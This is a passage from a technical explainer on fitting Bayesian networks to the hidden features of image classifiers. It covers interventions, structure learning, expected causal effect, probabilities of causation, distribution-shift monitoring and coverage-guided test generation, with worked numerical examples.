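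Randomly zeroing features fills rows that ordinary photographs leave empty. Suppose the head and outline features are both on in 1,000 photographs and neither ever appears alone. With random zeroing, about 90 runs will have only the head feature off, another 90 will have only the outline feature off, and about ten will have both off. Larger combinations are still rare, since any particular three features are zeroed together in only one run in 1,000.

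Random zeroing can also counter confounding, because the choice of feature doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. But the benefit is small if zeroed and untouched runs go into the same table. In the street-photograph example, the head feature's true effect on the probability of "pedestrian" was 0.40, but the observed difference was 0.64 because of the lighting. Suppose the lighting has no node in the network, and the program zeroes the head feature in 10% of runs:

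- In 45% of runs the feature is on, and the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.82, as before.
- In another 45% the feature is off of its own accord, and the probability is 0.18.
- In the remaining 10% the program has zeroed the feature, and the probability is 0.30.

The average over all runs with the feature off is about 0.20, so the estimated effect is 0.62, barely better than 0.64. Using only the zeroed runs for the "off" state would give the correct 0.30. The "on" state can't be corrected this way because the experiment never forces a feature on. The authors only zeroed features because their codes are still grids, not single values, so to switch a head on they would have had to choose where in the picture to put it.

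Zeroed runs also don't belong in the zeroed feature's own table, which should describe how its parents normally influence it. Including them would lower the head feature's probability in light photographs from 0.8 to 0.72. The authors report only that they fitted each node's table to the dataset, so it is unclear whether they separated the runs in either of these ways.

### Why change the code and not the activations?

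The program uses an autoencoder rather than zeroing activations directly. Harradon and colleagues argue that activations are correlated in complicated ways, so a direct edit can produce values that no image could produce. The classifier's response to those values might be misleading.

Suppose two activations always have nearly the same value because they respond to the same edge. If both are 5, setting only one to 0 creates a pair of values that never occurs in practice. An autoencoder trained on real activations can represent both with a single number in its code. When that number is set to 0, the decoder lowers both activations together. The sparsity loss pushes most of the code towards 0, so this is also a common value for a coded feature.

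This is a reasonable expectation, but the authors do not test it. It is more convincing for correlations within a feature than between features. When the program zeroes the head feature and leaves the outline on, the decoder receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. Such combinations also add the most to the tables. Comparing the decoded activations with those from real photographs of, say, people with their heads hidden would show how far the decoder can be trusted here.

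### The thin input end

Harradon and colleagues wanted a chain of effects from the input to the output, but their fitted network has no nodes for pixels or regions of the image. The parents of the shallowest features are the photograph's class label and any other labels in the data. For the pedestrian classifier, the top of the graph may therefore be little more than a yes-or-no node for whether the photograph shows a pedestrian.

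This node stands for the correct answer, and the classifier's output is at the other end of the graph. The arrow from it makes some sense, since a person in the street causes edges in the photograph. But a user cannot ask what would happen if someone painted over the lower half of the picture, because no variable represents that change. For later versions, the authors mention darkness as a condition that might explain misclassifications.

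The top of the graph also implies that the shallowest features are independent of one another once we know the labels. This is rarely true of photographs, because a change in the light affects many edges at once. Berthier and colleagues make a stronger assumption, since their first-layer features have no parents and the graph therefore treats them as fully independent. PCA only makes the component scores uncorrelated, which is weaker than making them independent, and ICA only approximates independence.

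Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the inputs more carefully, assuming that pixels do not cause one another but may share a hidden cause, such as the scene in front of the camera. Painting over one patch of a picture, for example, does not change the patches next to it. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead keeps causal arrows among the inputs and adds an arrow from each input to the classifier's output. This suits pixels less well than inputs such as income and age, whose causal order a person may know.

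### Hidden common causes from compression

Further down the graph, the layered arrows imply that, given all the features of one layer, earlier layers add no information about later ones and the features of the next layer are independent of one another. Both implications hold for a layer's complete activations in an ordinary layered classifier, because those activations determine everything after them. They may not hold for a handful of features, because details the features leave out can still influence later layers.

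How much information can bypass the features depends on the method. Berthier and colleagues extract features from the classifier without changing how it runs, so information that the component scores omit can still reach the output. Harradon and colleagues insert their autoencoders into the classifier, so the later layers receive only what the code contains. But those layers receive whole grids, while the nodes of the Bayesian network are binned averages. The position of a head, or the exact strength of its activation, can therefore affect several later features without appearing in the graph.

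Suppose a feature's average has four equally common values, 1 to 4, and the node records only whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Two later features, A and B, each switch on with probability 0.1 when the value is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2, and neither influences the other. Among photographs with a low value, each is on with probability 0.30, and both are on with probability (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13. Learning that A is on therefore raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.13/0.30 ≈ 0.43, because a value of 2 is then more likely. The difference between 1 and 2, which the node doesn't record, acts as a hidden common cause of A and B, just as unmodelled lighting would.

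This problem is familiar in statistics. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that two variables can be independent given a third but dependent given a binned version of it. Their test uses the binned data to estimate correlations between the original values, assuming that those values follow bell curves after a suitable rescaling. It is meant for data that are already binned when collected, such as ratings. Someone studying a classifier has the original averages and can test them directly. This would show which dependencies come from the binning, but the finished tables would still use the bins.

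In many modern classifiers, skip connections create another unmodelled route by passing a layer's output directly to a much later layer, which also receives the output of the layer just before it. If a skip connection carries information around a modelled layer, that layer's features cannot account for everything that follows. Berthier and colleagues restrict their method to sequential networks, which avoids the problem. In designs that add the skipped values back into the main path, a researcher can instead model the layer just after the addition, where the routes have merged. Otherwise the graph needs extra arrows from earlier layers.

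### Learning the arrows from data

Structure learning uses the data to choose which arrows to draw. Harradon and colleagues did not use it, but they suggest it as a way to remove some of the arrows between their fully connected layers. Structure learning methods fall into three main families.

Constraint-based methods look for variables that become independent once we take others into account. The PC algorithm, the best known of them, begins with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line as soon as it finds that the two variables are independent, either on their own or given some set of the others. The pattern of independence then determines some of the directions. For example, if the remaining lines connect B to both A and C, and A and C are independent until we condition on B, both arrows must point into B.

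Score-based methods instead compare whole graphs. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which sets a graph's fit against its number of arrows. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, write each node's share of it as

−log L + λ k log n

where L is the likelihood of the data, k the number of arrows into the node, n the number of observations and λ the strength of the penalty. Lower is better. With 1,000 photographs and λ = ½, an extra arrow must raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to be worth adding. Greedy equivalence search starts with no arrows, adds whichever one improves the score most until none helps, and then removes arrows for as long as that helps.

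Continuous methods avoid this step-by-step search, which is slow because the number of possible graphs is enormous. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced NOTEARS, which puts the strengths of all possible arrows into a table of weights W and adjusts them together. In its basic form, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and the method minimises

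(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

Here X is the table of data, the first term measures the prediction error, and the second pushes unneeded weights to zero. For yes-or-no variables, logistic regression can replace the weighted sum. The difficulty is to prevent cycles, since a Bayesian network cannot have any. NOTEARS requires that

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables. W∘W contains the squares of the weights, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel out. Its k-th power has non-zero entries on the diagonal only if some path of k arrows returns to its start. The matrix exponential e^(W∘W) adds up all the powers, each divided by k!, and the trace tr sums the diagonal. The result is exactly d when there are no cycles and larger when there are.

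DAGMA, the method of Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), uses a different function for the same purpose:

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

Here I is the identity matrix, and s must be larger than the largest absolute eigenvalue of W∘W. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) explains that this excludes no valid solution, because all the eigenvalues are zero when the graph has no cycles.

If two variables have arrows in both directions, each with a weight of 0.5, the NOTEARS penalty is about 0.063 and the DAGMA penalty with s = 1 is about 0.065. Removing either arrow brings both penalties to zero. The penalties differ much more for longer cycles. For a loop of ten arrows whose squared weights are all 0.5, the DAGMA penalty is about 0.001, but the NOTEARS penalty is only about 0.000000003 because NOTEARS divides the contribution of a cycle of k arrows by k!. Bello and colleagues also report that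 their DAGMA penalty takes about a tenth of the time to compute.

If all the arrows must run from earlier layers to later ones, no cycle can form and neither penalty is needed. Structure learning then only has to choose which parents each feature keeps.

Continuous methods can also reverse an arrow when a feature is rescaled, which is a risk because the features' units are arbitrary. Let x have variance 1, and let y be x plus independent noise of variance 1. With the arrow from x to y, the total squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, and with the opposite arrow it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method correctly selects the first. If every value of y is halved, the errors become 1.25 and 1, and the method selects the wrong arrow. Zheng and colleagues cite proofs that minimising this kind of error recovers a true graph under suitable conditions, but an autoencoder's training does not guarantee that its features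 have the right scales.

### Why observations leave some directions open

Observations alone often cannot determine which way an arrow points. In the street-photograph example, the arrow between darkness and the head feature could also run the other way. The head feature would be on in half of the photographs, and a photograph would be light with probability 0.8 if the feature is on and 0.2 if it is off. The two graphs give the same probabilities for all four combinations of lighting and feature, but the reversed one implies that switching on the head feature would make the street more likely to be light.

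The same happens with three variables. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and imply no other independences. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) explains that observational data identify only the class, even when the usual assumptions hold. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) mentions that stronger assumptions about the form of the distribution, or data from interventions, can narrow the possibilities within the class.

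The known order of a classifier's layers is a third source of arrow directions. In *Do we become wiser with time?*, Bang and Didelez (2023) sort variables into tiers and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. In their example, with seven variables in three tiers, the independences alone give directions to two of the seven connections, and adding the tiers raises this to six. For a classifier, each modelled layer would be a tier, and the order of the layers would set the direction of every arrow between them. But the order cannot show whether a connection exists, as *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) points out, so that still has to be inferred from the data.

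### Arrows within a layer

Two features of the same layer may also be related, but the design doesn't determine which way an arrow between them should point. The classifier computes all the activations of a layer from the previous one, so no feature in the layer comes before another. If two of them are still related once we know the features of the previous layer, it is probably because the compression left out a detail.

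Structure learning can still draw an arrow between two features of the same layer. In Bang and Didelez's example, two of the four newly directed connections lie within a tier. If A → C and C is connected to D, but A and D are not connected, an arrow from D to C would leave a recognisable pattern in the data. When that pattern is absent, the arrow must run from C to D. This inference is valid only if there are no hidden common causes. If C and D are features of one layer, the conclusion would be false, because the classifier computes neither from the other.

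Arrows within a layer can still be useful if they represent something other than cause and effect. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) connects the features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with arrows running from broad features to more specific ones. For example, one feature responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to words such as "appeal", and to terms for the parties in a case. All three are active in 442 of the 484 places where the specific feature is active. The method chooses parents by how often they are active together with the child and how well they help to reconstruct its contribution, so the arrows describe how the features are organised. They give no reason to expect that the model computes the specific feature from the broad ones, so it would be a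 mistake to read them as do() arrows.

Some methods allow for hidden common causes. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the FCI algorithm for this reason. FCI is a relative of PC that can leave open whether two variables are related by an arrow or by an unseen cause. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) combines this kind of graph with tiers, which would suit compressed features well. However, these methods produce a class of possible graphs, often a larger one than PC's, and a researcher must choose one graph before filling in its probability tables.

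### When features determine one another

Constraint-based methods also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. Li and colleagues point out that deterministic relations always violate this assumption. A classifier consists entirely of such relations, since the same input always produces the same activations.

In a chain X → Y → Z where X completely determines Y, Y cannot vary once we know X, so it has no further relation to Z. The PC algorithm therefore removes the line between Y and Z, although the arrow is real. It also removes the line between X and Z, because X adds no information about Z once we know Y. Z ends up with no connections, even if it is the classifier's output and depends entirely on the other two.

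Compression and binning make most relations between features inexact, but near-deterministic relations are still a problem. If an early head feature and a later one agree in 99% of 1,000 photographs, only the ten or so where they disagree can show which one the output follows. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), relations between neighbouring points on a grid are likely to be near-deterministic, which is another reason not to use the individual cells of a feature's grid as nodes.

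Li and colleagues show that an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph can handle deterministic relations, because it relies on the weaker assumption that the true equivalence class accounts for the data with fewer arrows than any other. Such searches are practical only for small graphs, so their method first finds groups of variables that determine one another and searches exhaustively only around those. Even the weaker assumption fails if Y is an exact copy of X, because the graphs X → Y → Z and Y ← X → Z fit the data equally well with two arrows each.

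No number of photographs can decide between them. An engineer can, by zeroing Y while leaving X alone and checking whether Z changes.

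## What questions can the fitted network answer?

Once the tables are filled in, a program can calculate the probability of any variable given any of the others, or given an intervention. Harradon and colleagues used this to rank a classifier's features by their effect on its output. Berthier and colleagues used it mainly to monitor and test classifiers. All the answers describe the Bayesian network, and they describe the classifier only as far as the two match.

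### Four kinds of query

The street-photograph network is small enough to show the basic queries. In forward prediction, the user observes a feature f and asks how likely an output y is. The program adds up the probabilities over every combination r of the remaining variables:

P(y | f) = Σ_r P(y, r | f)

With the head feature on, the probability of "pedestrian" was 0.82.

Backward inference starts from the output and asks which feature values probably lie behind it. It uses Bayes' rule:

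P(f | y) = P(y | f) P(f) / P(y)

If the output is "no pedestrian", the head feature is off with probability 0.82 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.82.

The most probable explanation is the one combination of values for all the unobserved variables that best fits the evidence e:

x* = argmax_x P(x | e)

For "no pedestrian", the most probable combination is a dark photograph with the head feature off, with a probability of 0.72. The other three combinations have a total probability of 0.28.

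An intervention removes one variable's own table from the product that defines the network. For every combination in which xᵢ has the chosen value a,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xᵢ = a)) = ∏_{j≠i} P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

and all other combinations have probability zero. Switching the head feature on everywhere gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.70.

Berthier and colleagues call the forward query "causal reasoning", although it conditions on a feature's observed value rather than setting it. The two operations give the same result for features in the first modelled layer, which have no parents, but can differ for deeper features, as the gap between 0.82 and 0.70 shows. Berthier and colleagues describe these queries as a way to understand a classifier, but their experiments are about testing and include none.

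The most probable explanation is appealing because it gives the user a complete scenario. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) classes this type of explanation as explanation of the evidence, as opposed to showing what the network encodes or how the program reached a result. One drawback is that the most probable combination may not contain the most likely value of each variable. Suppose features A and B are both on in 40% of cases, only B is on in 30%, and both are off in 30%. The most probable combination has A on, even though A is off in 60% of cases.

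The scenario also assigns a value to every variable, relevant or not. In a medical example from *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021), the most probable explanation is that the patient smokes and has bronchitis, but it also includes values for an X-ray and a visit to Asia. For a network with 50 hidden features, the explanation would list 50 values. Methods for finding the most relevant explanation keep only the variables that bear most on the evidence.

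### The expected causal effect

A user with many features needs to know which of them to look at first. Harradon and colleagues rank features by a measure that they call the expected causal effect. They first define the effect on an output y of setting a feature X to the value x, given some evidence Z:

Effect(x → y, Z) = P(y | do(x), Z_X) − P(y | Z_X)

Z_X is the part of the evidence that is not downstream of X. The usual definition compares two interventions, such as switching a feature on and switching it off. This one compares an intervention with leaving the classifier alone. The expected causal effect is then the average over the feature's possible values, weighted by how likely they are given all the evidence:

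E = Σ_x P(x | Z) · Effect(x → y, Z)

The observed output is downstream of every feature, so it is used only to compute the weights. If the effects were also conditioned on it, both probabilities in each effect would be 1 and every effect would be zero.

Suppose a concept C is on in 80% of photographs and nothing confounds it with the output. The probability of y is 0.9 if someone switches C on and 0.3 if someone switches it off. Without an intervention, P(y) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

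| | C on | C off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of y after the intervention | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Effect, compared with 0.78 | +0.12 | −0.48 |
| Weight before the output is known | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight once the output is known to be y | 0.92 | 0.08 |

With the first pair of weights, the expected effect is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 0. With the second pair, it is about 0.074.

The zero is not a coincidence. Without confounding, the interventional probabilities always average out to P(y), so every feature scores zero until there is some evidence, no matter how strongly it influences the output. If the evidence is the output itself, some algebra turns the measure into

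E = Σ_x P(x) (P(y | do(x)) − P(y))² / P(y)

This is the variance of the output's probability across the feature's values, divided by P(y). It is never negative, so a feature that suppresses "pedestrian" can score as high as one that promotes it, and the user cannot tell from the ranking alone which is which.

The score also depends on how common the feature is. If C were on in only 1% of photographs, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, its score would fall from 0.074 to 0.012. The score depends on the classifier's answer too. For photographs labelled "not y", the effect of C on that label is 0.26, three and a half times the 0.074 for photographs labelled "y". The simple difference between switching C on and switching it off is 0.6 in all of these cases. The difference is therefore better for measuring how strongly the classifier responds to a concept, while the expected effect is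 better for measuring how much a concept contributed to the answers the classifier actually gave.

The paper's explanation does not quite match its formula. Harradon and colleagues write that once the output is known to be true, the effect of any variable on a false output is zero. In the example, however, the formula gives an effect of −0.074 on the false output, because the effects on the true and false outputs must sum to zero.

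### Which features mattered to the pedestrian classifier

Harradon and colleagues applied their method to three classifiers, one for birds and two for pedestrians, and published a list of scores for one of the pedestrian classifiers. It was VGG16, a widely used image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained on the Inria collection of pedestrian photographs. The list covers 14 features from five levels, where level 0 is the shallowest autoencoder.

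| Feature | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|
| Strongest at level 4 | 0.175 |
| Strongest at level 3 (a person's outline) | 0.097 |
| Strongest at level 2 | 0.057 |
| Strongest at level 1 | 0.028 |
| Strongest at level 0 | 0.017 |
| Weakest of all (feet, level 3) | 0.0007 |

The outline scores over 100 times as high as the feet. The authors suggest that visible feet may matter little to the classifier. This is reasonable, but the feet feature could also have a strong effect and rarely be on, because the score depends on both how much a feature changes the output and how often it is on. If half of the outputs are "pedestrian", a score of 0.0007 could belong to a feature that is on in half of the photographs and changes the probability of "pedestrian" by 4 percentage points, or to one that is on in one photograph in 1,000 and changes it by 60 points. The authors dropped the features that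 hardly vary, which makes the second case unlikely, but they do not report how often the feet feature is on.

The explanation of this classifier begins with its most influential feature, which readers cannot interpret because the paper neither names it nor shows a picture of it. The feature's position is also unclear, because the paper places it at level 4, which would be a fifth autoencoder, but describes training three or four.

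The scores of the strongest features rise steadily with depth. Later layers may contain more decisive features, but the measure would tend to produce this pattern even if they didn't. If switching A on raises the probability of B by 0.6, and switching B on raises the probability of the output by 0.6, then A raises the probability of the output through B by only 0.36, and the formula squares the difference. A low score for an early feature therefore doesn't mean the classifier could do without it. Comparing features within a level is safer than comparing them across levels.

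Scores can also be calculated for a single photograph. In one picture of a pedestrian, the outline scored 0.13, higher than any other feature, including the one that ranks first overall. The authors propose that such differences could help an engineer find out why a particular photograph was misclassified, but they do not work through an example.

The ranking is the only query that the paper carries out. It runs no counterfactual queries, including the promised one about a car turning right, and none of its three classifiers steers a car. It also leaves an interactive tool for querying the network to later work. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is a report from the same company, three years later, on its work for DARPA. It concludes that causal models allow rich explanations but that it isn't always clear how to present them. It also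 finds that people form badly wrong ideas of how an AI system works and are slow to give them up.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A single score can't show whether a concept is something the classifier requires or merely something that helps. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, separate four relations between a concept C and a class T:

- C is necessary if every image that the classifier puts in T has C.
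- C is sufficient if every image with C ends up in T.
- C is negative necessary if no image in T has C.
- C is negative sufficient if every image without C ends up in T.

They do not use a Bayesian network. To detect a concept, they copy the part of the classifier after a chosen layer and retrain the copy to recognise the concept from that layer's activations. They then run the original and the copy on a set of unlabelled images and look for counterexamples. For necessity, a counterexample at threshold t is an image whose class probability is above t while its concept probability is below 1 − t. Two proportions measure how rare these are:

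P = share of images with T above t that have C above 1 − t

R = share of images with C below 1 − t that have T below t

The necessity score is the average of 2PR/(P + R) over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It is near 1 if there are no counterexamples. If the two probabilities are independent and evenly spread, P and R both equal the threshold, so the score is 0.5.

The method recovered relations that the authors had built into the training data. They trained one classifier on pictures of dogs and cats with the correct animal's name written on each one. The caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". When the training captions were random words, the method found no tangible relation. In a set of coloured digits, the colours reserved for the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for that class and 0.93 as negative necessary for the digit 0.

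Another test used pictures with all four combinations of animal and caption. The caption "cat" scored 0.96 as negative necessary for "dog", so the classifier was relying on the caption rather than the animal. A gradient-based score was wrongly positive for every picture, which supports Harradon and colleagues' objection to gradients. The test is convincing because the researchers varied the caption independently of the animal. On ordinary photographs, the scores describe only which features occur together. If outlines and heads always appear together, both will seem necessary for "pedestrian", even if the classifier doesn't use one of them.

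A fitted Bayesian network gives the corresponding frequencies directly. In the worked example above, the concept is on in 92% of the photographs labelled y, but this frequency does not show whether those photographs would have lost the label without the concept. Tian and Pearl (2013) use this type of question to define necessity and sufficiency in *Probabilities of Causation*. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the output would not have been y with the concept off, given that the concept was in fact on and the output was y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that switching the concept on would have produced y, given that the concept was in fact off and the output was not y.

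These are counterfactual quantities, so the tables fix only a range for each. Let p₁ be the probability of y with the concept on and p₀ the probability with it off, with no confounding and p₁ at least as large as p₀. Then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, PN lies between 0.67 and 0.78, and PS between 0.86 and 1. So the concept is present in 92% of the y photographs, but it was needed for the label in at most 78% of the y photographs that contain it. For the light street photographs, where the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, the second formula gives a range of 0.8 to 1. The two ways of filling in the 100 photographs gave the two ends of this range.

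The lower limits are exact if switching the concept on never makes a photograph lose the label y. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. An engineer can look for violations by running the same photographs with the concept switched on and off. More knowledge of the causal diagram can also narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) intervenes on concepts inside a vision-language model. To test whether a concept is necessary, it replaces the part of the model's activations that represents the concept and checks whether the model still gives its original answer. To test whether the concept is sufficient, it restores that part and checks whether the model gives a correct answer again.

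*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines a bird classifier that first predicts 112 concepts, with 97.7% accuracy, and then predicts the species from them. When each concept was set to "absent" in turn, concepts that were present accounted for only 41.6% of the total movement in the output. The other 58.4% came from concepts already labelled absent, where the change should have made almost no difference. The small values the classifier gave these concepts evidently carried information about the species. A Bayesian network with two bins per concept would probably have missed this, because most of those values would fall in the "off" bin both before and after the change.

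### Monitoring a classifier in use

Engineers can use a fitted network even if nobody has named its features. Berthier and colleagues propose two ways to detect when a classifier is receiving inputs unlike its training data.

The first method is to compare tables. The engineer collects inputs from daily use, keeps the same features, intervals and arrows, and fills in a second set of tables. Differences between the two sets suggest distribution shift, meaning that the inputs have changed. In the street-photograph network, suppose the share of dark photographs rises from 50% to 90% in winter. The share of photographs labelled "pedestrian" falls from 50% to about 24%. The table for darkness changes and the other two stay the same, so the engineer can see that the lighting accounts for the fall. If a new camera blurs small details, the head feature's table will probably change instead.

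Some differences will arise by chance. An entry of 0.50 based on 46 photographs typically varies by about 0.07 from one sample to the next. The paper gives no rule for how large a difference should raise an alarm. Omitted variables can also alter a conditional table, so the table that changes may not be where the problem began.

The second method checks one input at a time and flags any input to which the network assigns probability zero. The network multiplies one table entry per feature, so a single zero entry makes the whole probability zero. Inputs used to fill the tables are never flagged, but ordinary new ones can be. Suppose the tables contain 100 entries that each apply to one photograph in 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, each entry has a 37% chance of never occurring, so about 37 of the entries will be zero. Roughly 3.7% of ordinary new photographs will then be flagged.

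The method can also miss unusual inputs. It checks each feature only against its parents, so an input passes if each feature's value has occurred before with its parents' values, even if all the values have never occurred together. An image that is unusual in a way no feature captures will also pass. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues later tested this kind of monitoring on deliberately manipulated images, a test that is relevant to how well the network represents the classifier.

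### Checking how thorough a test set is

A classifier can do well on a test set that leaves much of its behaviour untested. Berthier and colleagues fill in the tables from the test set and look for entries close to zero. They define two scores using a small threshold ε.

Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals that occur with a probability of at least ε, averaged over all the features. Feature-dependence coverage is the share of entries in a feature's conditional probability table that are at least ε, averaged over the features that have parents. It doesn't count an entry as missing if the feature's interval is itself too rare, because feature coverage already penalises that.

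Their example has two features in each of three layers, and every feature has two intervals. All the intervals are common enough, so feature coverage is 100%. Four features have parents, and each of their tables has eight entries. Two of the tables are complete and the other two have one zero each, so the dependence coverage is

(8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16 ≈ 94%

The two zeros are combinations that no test image has tried, and they suggest what to test next.

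A zero can also mean that the classifier never produces the combination, in which case no test image could make the entry nonzero. If a feature has two intervals and its parents fully determine which one it falls in, every row of its table contains a 1 and a 0, so its dependence coverage cannot exceed 50% with any test set. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the zeros, but it does not by itself prove that the testing was poor.

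Berthier and colleagues built the scores into DeepConcolic, a tool that generates test images. The tool picks a feature interval that the test set does not reach and finds the test image that comes closest to it. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest pixel change that should move the feature into the interval. If the new image is close to the old one but the classifier gives it a different label, the new image is an adversarial example.

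They ran the tool 360 times for each kind of coverage on classifiers of handwritten digits. Each run started from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images and lasted up to 100 rounds. In the feature-coverage runs, between 10% and 60% of the rounds produced a new test image. Coverage rose in jumps and often stayed flat for long stretches, because an image that moves towards an interval without reaching it doesn't increase coverage. Whether the features came from PCA or ICA made no visible difference.

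Most of the adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 rounds, and most came from setups with extra intervals outside the range of the training data. This helps testers by suggesting where a classifier is likely to fail. Many of the dependence-coverage runs stopped early, some because every conditional entry had reached the threshold, even though some intervals were still uncovered, and others because the tool had run out of combinations to try.

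### Weighting features by importance

These scores treat all features alike. To find out which deserve more attention, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, disturb one feature at a time and see how much the probabilities change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each training image into a list of feature intervals and calculate the probability of that list under the fitted network.
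2. Move one feature to a neighbouring interval in every list, choosing at random if there are two neighbours, and calculate the probabilities again.
3. Measure the distance d between the old and new probabilities.
4. Repeat this for every feature and convert the distances into weights that add up to 1.

The formula for the weight of feature f is

w_f = exp(d_f) / Σ_g exp(d_g)

In the paper's example with six features, a distance based on correlation ranges from 0.142 to 0.448. The two largest weights are 0.192 and 0.182, and equal weights would be 0.167 each. The exponential formula therefore gives the features nearly equal weights, even though their distances differ by up to about threefold.

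The formula can also give practically all the weight to one feature. It would do so if distance were measured by the sum of absolute differences, one of ten kinds of distance the paper calculates for the same features. These distances run from 150 to 360, and the second largest is 340. The feature that would get the weight is not the one that leads by correlation. The choice of distance therefore largely determines the result, and the paper offers no clear reason to prefer one.

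The procedure alters the recorded intervals but not the classifier, so it measures how improbable the altered lists are under the Bayesian network. A feature closely tied to its neighbours can score high even if the classifier's answer doesn't depend on it. Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not relate the features to the classifier's decisions. The expected causal effect has quirks, but it does concern the classifier's output.

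The authors also refit the tables after shifting each feature, to see which other features it affects. Shifting a feature in the second layer changed the tables of the third, but shifting one in the first layer did not. The lack of an effect from the first layer follows from the method, though the authors find it surprising. The method calculates third-layer tables from the recorded values of the second and third layers, and changing the first layer's records doesn't change those values. The result is therefore not evidence that early features don't influence later ones.

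A follow-up paper, *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023), replaces the simple average in each coverage score with a weighted one and directs the test generator to the features with the largest weights first. It also drops the exponential and divides each distance by the total, which preserves the differences between features.

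The experiments used classifiers for pictures of clothing and for small photographs of ten kinds of object. With the unweighted scores, 254 of 256 runs had not reached full coverage after 100 rounds, and typical final coverage was about 0.87. Final coverage was generally higher with the weighted scores. In one run described in detail, unweighted coverage rose from 0.81 to 0.84, with two new intervals reached and one adversarial example. Weighted coverage rose from 0.84 to 0.90, with three new intervals and three adversarial examples.

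The higher weighted scores are weak evidence of better testing, because the weighted and unweighted scores use different scales. In the detailed run, the weighted score was already higher before the tool generated any images. The largest improvement was in the score that combines both kinds of coverage. The unweighted version of this score multiplies the two values, while the weighted version, as defined in the paper, can either multiply them or average them feature by feature. If both values are 0.8, multiplying gives 0.64 and averaging gives 0.8. A fairer comparison would count the classifier errors that each method finds with the same number of test images.

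## Does the fitted network behave like the classifier it explains?

A fitted Bayesian network returns a probability for every query, even when the classifier behaves differently. Researchers can test the match by comparing the two models' outputs on the same inputs. A stricter test is to change the same feature in both models and compare the effects. Whether the network helps people understand or use the classifier has to be tested separately. A network can match the classifier's labels without reproducing how the classifier reaches them, and people can be satisfied with a false explanation, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the others.

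Harradon and colleagues report none of these tests. Their results consist of feature rankings and rows of similar photographs. They do not publish the final value of the deep loss, and even a very low value would be evidence only about the autoencoders, not about the Bayesian network fitted to them afterwards. The evidence has to come from related work.

### Predicting labels with the Bayesian network

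The networks of Berthier and colleagues have no node for the correct label, so they cannot classify images. Alshareef added a label node in a 2023 University of Liverpool doctoral thesis, *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*. To label an image, the program runs it through the classifier and converts the activations of three hidden layers into feature intervals. It then picks the label with the highest probability given those intervals.

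Alshareef compared giving the new node only the features of the deepest modelled layer as parents with giving it every feature in the network. Connecting every feature uses more information but needs a much larger table. The largest network in the experiments had nine features with four intervals each, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of values. Anything bigger needed too much computation to run on an ordinary processor.

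Alshareef tested the deepest-layer wiring on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). The test used three to five principal components per layer, with each component's values divided into five intervals. The attacked images come from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Each figure is the accuracy on 10,000 test images.

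| Test images | Classifier | 3 features per layer | 4 features per layer | 5 features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.78% | 82.91% | 91.66% | 97.67% |
| MNIST, attacked | 60.45% | 56.70% | 61.53% | 63.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.03% | 71.49% | 78.16% | 87.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attacked | 45.13% | 44.34% | 46.65% | 47.89% |

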